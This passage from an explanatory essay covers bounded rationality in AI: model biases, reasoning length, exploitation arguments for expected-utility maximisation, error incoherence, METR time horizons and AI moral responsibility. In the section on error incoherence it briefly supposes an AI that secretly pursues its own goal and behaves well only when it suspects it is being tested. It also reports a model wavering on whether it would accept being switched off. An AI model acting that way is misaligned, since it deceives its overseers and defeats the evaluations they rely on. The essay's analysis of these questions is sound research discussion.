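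Earlier studies found more human-like behaviour. *CogBias* (2026) cites two from 2024 in which models showed framing effects similar to people's, sometimes strengthened by training to follow instructions. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave classic psychology questions to models from 2023 and 2024. In one question, from Kahneman and Tversky, people start with 1,000 dollars and choose between another 500 for certain and an even chance of another 1,000. In a second, they start with 2,000 dollars and choose between losing 500 for certain and an even chance of losing 1,000. Both offer the same final amounts, but most people take the certain option in the first and gamble in the second.

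On six questions about preferences, Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer four times, while the older Claude 2 did so once. On ten questions about probability and evidence, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly, while the older Gemini 1.0 Pro answered only two correctly. In these experiments, more advanced models gave more human-like answers about preferences but more accurate answers about probability and evidence. The questions are famous, so larger models may also have reproduced more of the published answers from their training data. Telling models to act as rational investors made their answers only slightly more rational.

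In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) described 60 situations, such as a student preparing for an exam, and asked 16 models separately for the probability of success and of failure. The two should add up to 100 per cent. For 14 models the average total was between 4.2 and 16.6 points too high, while for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 it was 5.1 and 7.7 points too low. Cho and Koshiyama call a high total optimism and a low one pessimism. These totals show that the probabilities are incoherent, but not which outcome a model favours, since 60 per cent for success and 50 for failure give the same total as 50 for success and 60 for failure. The error disappeared when the question stated the relevant rate, such as a 25 per cent acceptance rate.

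They tested two other rules on some of the models. People break the conjunction rule in the Linda problem when they rate "feminist bank teller" as more likely than "bank teller". The dose-response rule requires a probability to keep rising, or keep falling, as evidence on one side gets stronger.

| Model | Conjunction errors (%) | Dose-response reversals (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 3 | 0 | 33.3 |
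| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 33.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 29.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 29.3 |
| Mistral Large | 10 | 27.8 |

Cho and Koshiyama suggest that training corrects one-step rules more easily than rules that apply across a series of judgements. Another possible explanation is that training data contains a great deal about the Linda problem and very little about dose-response tests. Some reversals may also be small ones caused by random variation, which can change the order of two nearly equal estimates.

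A model with accurate beliefs can still make poor choices. *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* describes an investment experiment in which irrelevant cues in the prompt changed the models' recommendations, while their probability estimates stayed close to the correct ones.

### Imitation, approval or lack of computation?

One explanation for these biases is that models imitate the people who wrote their training text. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi point out that systems that learn from human data can absorb biases from it, whereas rule-based programs get theirs from the people who wrote the rules. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) suggested that biases in language models could also come from the examples developers use to teach them to follow instructions, or from the human ratings used to improve their answers.

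Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested some of these explanations in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* by swapping instruction data between two models pretrained on large amounts of text, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. They trained each model on its own instruction data and on the other's, repeated this three times, and measured 32 biases. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data, but the groups were only weakly separated. On a scale where 0 means that groups overlap and 1 means that they are completely distinct, grouping by pretrained model scored 0.10 and by instruction data 0.03. OLMo and T5 also have different architectures, so their pretraining text may not be the only reason their biases differ.

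Later training can still have a large effect. Cho and Koshiyama compared 11 models before and after their developers turned them into chat assistants. The combined probability of success and failure rose by 15 to 41 points in all four Llama models and fell by 6 to 16 points in all five Qwen models. A company's complete process for training an assistant probably changes a model more than the limited retraining in the swapping experiment did. Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human approval makes models' preferences more human-like, while more data and computing power make their beliefs more accurate. They have not tested this.

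A lack of computation is the explanation closest to Simon's theory. *Cognitive Load Limits in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes that some errors occur when a task exceeds a capacity limit similar to those of human thought. If so, extra reasoning should reduce the errors, unless reasoning cannot relax the limit. Qwen3's handling of lotteries fits this prediction, but anchoring in Kraishan's experiment does not. The reversed endowment effect is also hard to explain as imitation of people, who make the opposite mistake. Training to be helpful seems a more likely cause, and researchers could test this by asking models for prices before and after that training.

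### How long to think

Chess programs have for decades had to limit how long they search before each move. A typical program looks one move ahead, then starts again and looks two moves ahead, then three, always keeping the best move found so far in case time runs out. Suppose these searches take 1, 3 and 9 seconds, and the next would take 27. A program with 20 seconds for the move has used 13 and can predict that another full search will not finish. It may move now and save the remaining 7 seconds for a harder position. Many programs also move immediately if they have only one legal move, and search for longer if their preferred move keeps changing. By following these rules, programs roughly estimate the value of a computation.

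A reasoning model usually has no such clock. It stops reasoning when it generates an end marker, and it learns during training when to generate one. This can be wasteful. In one of Tak and colleagues' examples, Qwen3-8B had to say whether it preferred 20 or 30 dollars. It wrote more than 300 words and decided to answer "indifferent" because an AI cannot receive money, but then chose the 30 dollars.

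*OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) reports that every reasoning model in its tests used at least 100 tokens to think about simple questions, and most used more than 1,300. The same models did much better than non-reasoning models on hard problems, so turning reasoning off would be a poor solution. Apart from OpenAI's GPT-OSS, every open model scored below 50 per cent on the benchmark, which rewards both short reasoning on easy questions and accuracy on hard ones.

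Models can also abandon a good idea too soon. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites a study by Wang and colleagues in which wrong answers used 225 per cent more tokens than right ones and contained 418 per cent more switches between lines of thought. Wang and colleagues call this underthinking because the model abandons each approach before finishing it, even though it writes more overall. Harder problems probably cause both more switching and more mistakes, so these figures do not prove that switching causes the mistakes.

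Longer reasoning can also reduce accuracy. *The Deterministic Horizon* describes work by Wu and colleagues, who found that accuracy first rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer. They attribute the fall to errors that build up from step to step. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of error, for example, a chain of 100 steps has only a 37 per cent chance of being error-free. They also found that more capable models do best with shorter reasoning.

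Users can request a token limit, but the model may not stay within it. Kraishan used an online service to request limits of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens whatever the limit, and DeepSeek-R1 exceeded the lowest limit in 79 per cent of its answers. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 used noticeably more tokens when the limit was raised, and it stayed far below the higher limits.

Developers can instead train a model to weigh the benefit of further reasoning against the computation it uses. One way is to reward correct answers and subtract a small penalty for every token. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and the penalty is 0.02 points per 1,000 tokens. The table compares short and long reasoning on two imaginary questions.

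| Question | Tokens | Chance of a correct answer | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | 98% | 0.978 |
| Easy | 1,300 | 99% | 0.964 |
| Hard | 100 | 30% | 0.298 |
| Hard | 1,300 | 60% | 0.574 |

The model gets the most reward by reasoning briefly about the easy question and at length about the hard one, so it has to learn to tell them apart. If the penalty were 0.50 per 1,000 tokens, short reasoning would get more reward even on the hard question, and training would teach the model to stop reasoning early. *OptimalThinkingBench* therefore uses both easy and hard questions to test methods for shortening reasoning.

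This is a form of metareasoning, but the model does not have to calculate whether each extra token is worthwhile, because training has already shaped how long it tends to reason. In much the same way, a designer looks for a bounded-optimal program before running it. The right penalty also depends on how much the answer matters. A model that helps to diagnose patients should reason for longer than one that answers quiz questions, even if the questions are equally hard.

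### Human and machine limits

Theories of bounded rationality developed around human limits, and a language model's limits are very different.

| Limit | A person | A language model |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term memory | About four to seven items | Often hundreds of thousands of tokens of text |
| Speed | Speaks about 150 words a minute | Often writes more than 1,000 words a minute |
| Experience | Hundreds of millions of words, plus a lifetime of seeing and acting | Trillions of words, sometimes with images and sound |
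| Copying | Impossible | As many copies as the hardware can run |
| Cost of more thought | Time, attention and tiredness | A price per token, plus delay |

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that models often cannot make good use of all the text they can hold in memory, partly because they learned mainly from shorter passages. But models have far more experience than people, at least of text. Someone who heard or read 30,000 words a day for 60 years would take in about 660 million words. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on more than 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 17,000 times as many words. This helps to explain why a model can know the textbook answer to a famous puzzle but struggle with a similar problem that few people have written about.

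A user can reduce random errors in a model's answers by asking ten copies and taking the average. But the copies share the model's constant biases, which averaging does not remove. Kraishan averaged ten answers to each version of a problem, and the anchoring effect remained. A committee of ten people might do better, since they have had different experiences and may make different mistakes.

Price matters most when a system answers many questions. At 10 dollars per million tokens, 1,300 unnecessary tokens cost 1.3 cents on one question but 13,000 dollars over a million questions. An AI agent that works for hours without supervision can also waste a lot of money on a single task. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) lists runaway use of resources among the recurring failures of such agents.

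Foster also points out that an agent's available actions and permissions limit what it can do. People choose these limits and can change them quickly. A program that can read a bank account but cannot make payments may fail to pay a bill even though it has identified the right action, and more memory or reasoning would not help.

### A limit or a theory of errors?

Every AI system is bounded, but a theory of errors also has to predict which mistakes a system will make. For example, if a particular limit causes an error, relaxing that limit should reduce the error. Qwen3 compared lotteries better when it could reason first, so a shortage of computation is a good explanation for many of the errors it made without reasoning.

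Anchoring is a harder case. People may anchor because they start from the number they have just heard and adjust it until further adjustment is not worth the effort. On that account, more thinking should reduce the bias, but in Kraishan's experiment it did not. A network of fixed size trained on a limited number of examples may instead have learned a rough method that extra reasoning does not correct. To test this, researchers would have to change the network or its training while keeping the amount of reasoning the same.

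Bounded rationality describes AI systems and partly explains their errors. It works best for errors that extra computation reduces, and it can also help explain why a model may do well to stop before it is certain. It does little to explain why a model would sell a mug for less than it would pay for one, since comparing two prices takes almost no computation. To correct that mistake, a developer should probably change the model's training before giving it more reasoning time.

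## Will more capable AI systems come closer to the ideal?

More capable AI systems will probably come closer to the ideal agent in some respects. Their beliefs should become more accurate, and their developers have good reason to remove inconsistencies that lose money. But the best-known argument that such systems will act as if they maximise expected utility has serious gaps. In experiments, larger models make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes do not reliably become more consistent.

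### The argument from exploitation

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro outlined the argument in 2008, and the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky later developed it. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, states a simple version, while noting that Yudkowsky's own views are more qualified:

1. If an agent violates any of the four axioms, someone can offer it a series of trades that leaves it certain to lose, as in a money pump.
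2. Highly capable AI systems will not be open to this kind of exploitation.
3. Highly capable AI systems will therefore satisfy all four axioms, and so will act as if they maximise expected utility.

The second step relies on the effort to make AI systems capable. Developers work to remove weaknesses, companies drop systems that perform badly, and AI increasingly helps to train the next generation. If being exploitable makes a system less competent, these efforts should make systems less exploitable. Levine describes a similar process, in which competition gradually selects agents that look like maximisers even if nobody designed them that way.

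### Continuity

According to Bales, philosophers have found money pumps for agents that violate completeness, transitivity or independence, but not for agents that violate continuity. Suppose an AI agent that runs a factory prefers a profitable day to a day with the machines off, and prefers either to a fatal accident. It will not accept any risk of an accident, however small, to make a profit. This violates continuity, because no mixture of the best and worst outcomes is as good as the middle one.

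Such an agent will give up one cent of profit to remove a 10 per cent risk of an accident. It will also give up one cent to remove a risk of one in a billion, because it prefers a profitable day minus a cent to a day with the machines off, and prefers a day with the machines off to any gamble on an accident. Bales calls this quasi-exploitation. The agent is not certain to lose from these trades, though they may look like bad bargains, because each one makes the factory slightly safer.

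A swindler might try to exploit an agent like this by promising to prevent a disaster in return for 100 pounds. The agent would still have to consider whether the swindler was lying and whether the money could prevent more disasters elsewhere. Bales therefore doubts that violating continuity makes an agent easy to exploit.

Some researchers even recommend violating continuity. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proposes lexicographic utilities for building useful agents that still allow people to switch them off. A lexicographic agent compares options on one scale and looks at the next scale only if there is a tie. For example, it might first compare options by whether people can still switch it off, and use usefulness only to break ties. No amount of usefulness could then make up for even a tiny loss of control, which violates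 continuity.

The argument can work without continuity, because mathematicians have models of agents that satisfy only the other axioms. But these models place fewer restrictions on behaviour, so they predict less. We could also assume continuity to keep the model simple, as long as we remember that a capable system need not satisfy it.

### Incomplete preferences

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that agents with incomplete preferences can also avoid exploitation. Suppose an agent is choosing a flat for a client and has no preference between one near the client's office and one by the sea. It still has no preference between them if the office flat comes with free parking, although it prefers the office flat with parking to the same flat without. This differs from indifference, because an indifferent agent would prefer the office flat once it came with parking.

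A landlord could try to exploit the agent with two swaps. He first offers the sea flat in exchange for the office flat with parking, then the office flat without parking for the sea flat. The agent has no preference against either swap, but if it accepts both, it ends up with its original flat minus the parking space.

Thornley's solution is for the agent never to choose an option worse than one it turned down earlier. The agent can accept the sea flat, but it must then refuse the office flat without parking, because it has already given up the same flat with parking. It avoids the loss without forming a preference between the office and the sea, and it only has to remember what it has turned down.

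One reply is that such an agent has complete preferences if we describe its options in more detail. It would swap the sea flat for the office flat without parking if it had started with the sea flat, but not if it had given up the parking space earlier. An observer could say that it has complete preferences over whole sequences of trades. Bales suspects that the exploitation argument for completeness works if we only want to model how AI systems behave, whereas Thornley is asking how they will decide. Describing the options this way preserves completeness but makes it less informative, because sequences of trades can be ranked in a huge number of ways.

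In 2023, John Wentworth and David Lorell gave a reply that matters more in practice, arguing that an agent can do better by filling the gaps in its preferences. Suppose an agent manages a park and a library, and accepts a change only if neither loses visitors. It expects one of two equally likely offers. One would give the park 10 more visitors and the library 1 fewer, and the other would do the reverse. The agent would refuse both. If it instead committed in advance to accept whichever offer came, the park and the library would each gain 4.5 visitors on average. By its own standards, the agent should therefore make this commitment, and it will then act as if it had an exchange rate between park visitors and library visitors.

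This gives a capable agent a reason to complete its preferences wherever it can foresee such offers, but it does not show that the agent would fill every gap. It also assumes that the agent can make the commitment, which its developers might prevent if they wanted the gap to remain.

### How much consistency is worth having?

Suppose that someone could, in principle, exploit every violation of the axioms. Capable systems might still not satisfy them all, because avoiding exploitation has costs as well as benefits. Bales points out that many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. Suppose three directors rank three plans as follows:

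| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

The board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Companies whose boards vote this way survive fierce competition, so either rivals rarely exploit such cycles or voting has advantages that outweigh the losses.

A money pump works only if someone knows about the agent's circular preferences, wants to exploit them and has the right goods to trade. If the agent would trade in circles only for a rare mineral, only someone with access to that mineral can profit. Satisfying the axioms also provides little protection against most of the ways people take advantage of one another. A fraudster can lie to a coherent agent, and a better-informed investor can beat it on the stock market. Developers may gain more by improving a system's knowledge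 of finance than by checking its preferences for cycles.

Maximising expected utility also takes computation. A system that always acted *as if* it maximised expected utility, without doing the calculation, would not avoid this difficulty, because it would still have to produce the right answer to every problem somehow. Approximations take much less computation, and the ideal-agent model may be a fairly good description of a system that uses them.

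Finally, an inconsistent AI system might not want to train a consistent successor. Suppose the system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A consistent successor must lack at least one of these preferences. If the successor prefers A to C, it may pay to exchange C for A. By the original system's preferences, it would be paying for a worse outcome.

Bales concludes that we should not expect capable systems to satisfy all the axioms, but he accepts that the pressure to avoid exploitation may bring them closer to maximising expected utility, particularly in common situations where people are likely to exploit them. This seems right. If a program that buys insurance for thousands of customers tends to pick whichever offer comes first, sellers will notice and take advantage, which gives its developers a reason to fix it. Hardly anyone will profit from an inconsistency in how it ranks things it rarely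 has to choose between, such as parrots and museums.

### What the conclusion would tell us

Even if the argument worked, we could not use its conclusion to predict much. Suppose an agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. Its preferences look circular, but it may like bananas best at noon, carrots best at one o'clock and apples best at two, in which case every trade was worth a penny to it.

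The same trick works for any behaviour. We can give a utility of 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else, and it will have maximised its utility. As Bales points out, knowing that an advanced AI system will act as if it maximises expected utility therefore doesn't help us predict what it will do unless we also know something about its goals. For example, we can predict that a chess program will take an undefended queen when doing so helps it to win if we know that it values only winning, but not if its utility function could be anything, since it might then prefer to give its own queen away.

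Bales suggests two ways to narrow down the goals. We could assume that future systems will come from training methods like today's and study the goals those methods produce, or we could assume that capable systems tend to have simple goals. Both require knowledge of real AI systems, which the original argument seemed to make unnecessary. Bales therefore recommends using several models side by side, including game theory and less formal ideas of what it means to pursue a goal.

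### Do the errors become more consistent?

Researchers can already measure one kind of consistency in current systems. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether models fail by repeating the same mistake or by making different ones. A system that competently pursued the wrong goal should fail in the same way every time, whereas a "hot mess" would fail in varying ways that serve no particular goal.

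They gave models the same task at least 30 times and divided the error into bias and variance, as in the bus example. Error incoherence is the share that comes from variance:

error incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

A value of 0 means that the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 means that its mistakes have no consistent direction. In the programming tasks, the researchers recorded which automatic tests each attempt passed. The table shows the result for a single test.

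| Attempts that pass | Total error | Bias² | Variance | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 out of 30 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 15 out of 30 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 24 out of 30 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.8 |

A high error incoherence is not necessarily bad. For a single test, error incoherence equals the pass rate, so it rises when a model becomes more reliable by going from rarely passing to usually passing. The researchers added up the errors over many tests, so their overall figures do not simply equal the average pass rate.

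The researchers ran their tests in the summer of 2025, mainly on models that were recent at the time: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, fixed bugs in real software, and answered questions about AI safety, such as whether they would accept being switched off. When the researchers repeatedly asked Sonnet 4 one question about being disconnected, it switched between two answers almost every time, though they chose this example because it was extreme.

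In every setting, errors were more incoherent when the model reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions usually need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question, splitting them by whether the reasoning was longer or shorter than the median. The two groups were about equally accurate, but errors were considerably more incoherent in the group with longer reasoning.

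When the researchers raised the models' reasoning budgets, however, accuracy improved and error incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. They suggest that larger budgets give models more opportunity to correct their mistakes.

Averaging several answers also reduced error incoherence. If a model has a squared bias of 0.1 and a variance of 0.2, its error incoherence is 0.67. Averaging ten independent answers reduces the variance to 0.02 and the error incoherence to 0.17. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this pattern by averaging up to 32 answers from o4-mini. The method is less useful for an agent that acts in the world, because actions such as deleting a file cannot be averaged.

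### Does size make a difference?

The effect of a model's size on error incoherence depended on the experiment.

| What the researchers compared | Effect on error incoherence |
|---|---|
| Larger and smaller Qwen3 models, easy general-knowledge questions | Lower in larger models |
| Larger and smaller Qwen3 models, hardest questions | Level or higher in larger models, with a noisy trend |
| Larger and smaller Gemma 3 models, hardest questions | Tended to be higher in larger models |
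| Larger and smaller Llama 3 models, hardest general-knowledge questions | No upward trend |
| Larger and smaller models trained to imitate an optimiser | Higher in larger models |

The last row comes from an experiment with very small models, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). Hägele and colleagues used an optimiser, a procedure that searches for the best value of something, to take small steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. They recorded 20,000 of its runs and trained the models to predict each next step. Each model then generated its own runs of 2,048 steps from thousands of starting points.

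Larger models ended up closer to the lowest point, but their bias fell much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. However, the models always chose the most probable next digit, so the variance came from different starting points, not from randomness between repeated attempts. The experiment is a better test of whether small imitation errors build up than of what goals a large model has.

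The researchers also included an earlier survey in which one group of people ranked 60 entities by intelligence and another group ranked them by coherence. The entities included AI models, animals, well-known people and organisations. The higher the first group ranked an entity for intelligence, the lower the second group tended to rank it for coherence. Only 11 people did the ranking, and they may have understood coherence differently. A large company may look incoherent because it pursues many goals, or because its departments undermine one another, and only the second is a failure to act consistently.

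These results are compatible with Mazeika and colleagues' finding that larger models' choices fit a utility function better. A model can have stable preferences between simple outcomes and still make scattered mistakes on difficult science questions.

### What the measure leaves out

Critics objected that error incoherence has little to do with whether a system has coherent goals. Suppose one model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, and a better model has a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.04. Error incoherence rises from 25 to 80 per cent, although bias and variance have both fallen. A program that gives the same wrong answer to every question scores 0, the best possible score. But an ideal player of rock-paper-scissors has to vary its moves at random so that its opponent cannot predict them.

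A model that consistently makes the same mistake may lack the necessary knowledge rather than have a wrong goal. Someone who always gives the wrong date for a battle is probably misinformed, not deceitful. The smallest models in the optimiser experiment missed the lowest point because they were bad at the task, so their bias is weak evidence of how a highly capable system with bad aims would behave.

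Other critics questioned the link between longer reasoning and scattered errors. Harder questions lead to more mistakes, and there is no obvious reason why a tendency to pursue the wrong goal should grow with difficulty, so variance could rise simply because the questions are harder. Comparing attempts at the same question only partly removes this problem. When a question has four possible answers, a short line of reasoning may plausibly lead to only one or two of them, while a longer one can be made to support any of them. The extra variety would then come from the question and not from a weakness in the model. Testing whether longer reasoning *causes* scattered errors requires controlling its length directly. When researchers raised the reasoning budgets, errors became slightly more consistent.

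Hägele and colleagues accepted part of the criticism. In their revised account, they adopt the narrower term "error incoherence" and describe its relationship with model intelligence as inconsistent. They also clarify that they measured what kind of errors models make, not how many. But they defend the measure as a way to predict how capable systems will fail. They argue that because companies train models to make fewer errors of every kind, it is worth knowing which kind will remain. A system that secretly pursued its own goal should produce consistent errors, which would count as bias.

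That last point holds only if the system reveals its goal during the test. If a system behaves well whenever it suspects it is being tested, there are no errors to measure. The researchers also acknowledge that bias could dominate if developers train a system towards a badly chosen goal, though they do not think this happened in their tasks. The experiments are good evidence that these models' failures on long tasks were hard to repeat, but weak evidence about the goals of much more capable systems.

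The disagreement extends to the theory. Hägele and colleagues argue that a language model is not naturally an optimiser, because very few of the ways it could behave amount to pursuing one fixed goal. Critics reply that very few of them amount to writing grammatical sentences either, yet training achieves that. Hägele and colleagues agree that training can produce optimisers, but say this takes considerable effort. Companies are making that effort because they want agents that can work towards a goal for a long time.

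### How long a task can AI systems complete?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures their progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then fits a curve to each AI agent's results to estimate the agent's time horizon, which is the length of task at which it should succeed half the time. A 2-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

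METR (2026) found that the longest horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Growth has been faster recently, and the longest horizon was about 16 hours in May 2026, according to Levine. Newsroom America reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that METR updated its measurements in November 2026 and added tasks that would take people far longer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues add in their account of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

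The trend is better established than the exact figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but one possible kind of error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 16-hour horizon could really be between about 7 and 37 hours.

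The same proportional increase in the horizon can also require different increases in ability. Fithian (2026) studied 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

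### Why long tasks require some coherence

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. A better example of a long task is repairing a complex program in which each repair exposes another fault. The agent has to remember what it has tried and keep working towards the same result.

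Suppose such a task requires 100 decisions in a row and a single mistake ruins it. To have an even chance of success, the agent has to get each decision right 99.3 per cent of the time, since 0.993¹⁰⁰ is about 0.5. An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes can be less reliable at each step. In either case, an agent that kept changing its aim would almost never finish.

Failures can still be scattered or consistent. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on each of the mixed tasks, variance would account for only a sixth of its total error. By Hägele and colleagues' measure, these errors would be fairly coherent. But GPT-5 most likely failed consistently because some tasks were beyond its ability, not because it was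 pursuing a different goal.

Competence in changing conditions also requires something like accurate beliefs. Levine gives the example of a thermostat wired to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room gets cold, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner and makes the room colder. To keep succeeding after changes like this, an agent has to respond as if it knows what causes what.

Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved a version of this for agents that make a single decision and whose goal is known. If an agent chooses almost as well as possible after each of a wide range of changes to its environment, an observer can work out an approximately correct causal model from its choices. Suppose a program prescribes drugs to cure as many patients as possible. Drug A works only on bacterial infections, while drug B works equally well on bacterial and viral ones. If the program switches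 to drug A once more than half of the infections are bacterial, it is acting as if A cures twice as large a share of bacterial infections as B does. An observer can work out the whole model from many such switching points. The closer the agent comes to always making the best choice, the more accurate the model must be.

### Why they do not require a single utility function

The theorem assumes that the observer knows the agent's goal. If the observer does not know it, the same behaviour can fit many combinations of goals and beliefs. For example, someone who watches a driver complete a journey by the coast road cannot tell whether the driver wanted to arrive quickly and thought that road was faster, or wanted a long drive and thought it was slower.

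Each of METR's tasks comes with a goal. An agent that repairs a program in one task and breaks into a practice computer in another has adopted two goals and kept to each for as long as it was useful. A single stable utility function would also determine how the agent trades one goal against another, and those trade-offs would stay the same when the wording or context changed. METR's time horizon does not measure this consistency. A model could finish a 16-hour programming task and still choose a different insurance policy when someone reverses the order of the offers.

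The tasks also have clear criteria for success, which many real decisions lack. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. It is harder to apply to choosing a research project, where success may take years to recognise. AI systems may therefore approach the ideal first in what Savage called small worlds, where someone has already defined the options and what counts as success.

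## Can an artificial agent itself be responsible?

AI systems can cause harm, and many can produce reasons for what they did, but probably no current system meets the usual conditions for moral blame. Philosophers disagree about whether a future one could. How close a system comes to the ideal agent does not show whether it can be blamed, because blame depends on abilities that neither the ideal nor the bounded model describes.

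### Four kinds of responsibility

Suppose a program decides what a factory does with its waste. It can pay 10,000 euros to have the waste treated, or release it into a river for nothing, which will make 40 people ill. If it chooses the river, the question "Who is responsible?" can mean several things. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, distinguish eight senses of the word, including these four:

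- **Causal responsibility.** Whose decision led to the illnesses?
- **Moral blame.** Who did wrong and deserves criticism for it?
- **Legal liability.** Who has to compensate the people who fell ill?
- **Answerability.** Who has to explain and justify the decision?

Someone can be responsible for a harm in one sense but not in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. They caused the explosion but may not be to blame for it. Under strict liability, a company may have to pay for a harm even if nobody there was careless. The waste program is clearly a cause of the illnesses, and if it includes a language model, it can also write a justification, but neither fact makes it blameworthy.

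### Control, knowledge and moral reasons

Most theorists accept at least two conditions for moral blame, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Responsibility*. The agent must have the right kind of control over what it does, and it must know certain things, such as what it is doing and which moral reasons apply to that action.

In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt offered a counterexample to an obvious definition of control, that the agent could have done something else. Jones is considering an action, and Black has a way to make him do it if he seems likely to decide against it. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never intervenes. Jones seems responsible for the action even though he could not have avoided it. Critics ask how Black could know what Jones was about to decide unless something had already determined the decision.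 Many of them think a decision determined in that way would itself rule out responsibility.

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza sided with Frankfurt in their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*. They focused on the process that actually produced the action, and called the relevant kind of control guidance control. *An Analysis of Fischer and Ravizza's View of Moderate Reasons-Responsiveness* explains that guidance control has two parts, one of which is that the process must be the agent's own. Roughly, this means that the agent sees its choices as affecting the world and accepts that others may fairly hold it to account for them.

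The other part is reasons-responsiveness. The agent must recognise reasons, including some moral ones, in a regular and understandable pattern, and must be able to act on them in at least some circumstances. Philosophers apply this test to addiction, for example. People addicted to drugs often refuse them when a police officer is nearby, or in return for a modest reward. Their drug use therefore responds to some reasons, even though many of them repeatedly try and fail to quit.

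### A perfectly consistent polluter

Suppose the waste program is an ideal agent whose utility is the factory's profit. Inspectors catch 1 per cent of illegal releases and fine the factory 200,000 euros for each one they catch. Releasing the waste therefore costs 2,000 euros on average, which is 8,000 less than treating it, so the program releases it.

If the inspectors caught 10 per cent of releases, the average fine would be 20,000 euros and the program would pay to treat the waste. It responds perfectly to financial reasons, controls what happens to the waste, and knows that 40 people will fall ill. Its preferences satisfy all four axioms of rational choice, but it would make the same choice if the number were 4,000. On Fischer and Ravizza's account, it cannot recognise moral reasons, so it is not a proper target of blame, although people have good reason to switch it off. Philosophers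 have a similar debate about psychopaths, who may know that an action is forbidden without seeing the harm as a reason against it.

The factory could change the utility function so that each illness counts as a loss of 500 euros. Forty illnesses would then count as a loss of 20,000 euros, and the program would treat the waste. Its choices would depend on the harm, but it is debatable whether it would be recognising a moral reason or only applying a number that someone gave it. If a doctor argued that 500 euros was far too low, a person might be persuaded. An ideal agent would change its valuation only if its utility function already gave weight to getting such questions right, because expected utility theory takes the function as given.

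Some philosophers think that responsible agents must be able to criticise and revise their aims. Others also require agents to have chosen the aims that guide their choices. This leads to a regress, because that earlier choice also depended on some aims, which the agent must have chosen too. No person could satisfy this requirement, so it gives no reason to treat machines differently from people.

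Being bounded does not disqualify an agent from being responsible either. Samuel Murray and Manuel Vargas describe Randy, who promises to buy bourbon on his way to work, starts thinking about a paper he is writing, and drives past the shop. Randy's attention is limited, but he still owes an apology. Murray and Vargas argue that he is responsible because the processes that direct his attention generally respond to his reasons, even though they failed this time. Some limits excuse particular failures, but if having limits ruled out blame, nobody could be blameworthy. *The responsibility of bounded agents* proposes developing a moral code that varies with an agent's computational architecture, and so could cover both people and machines.

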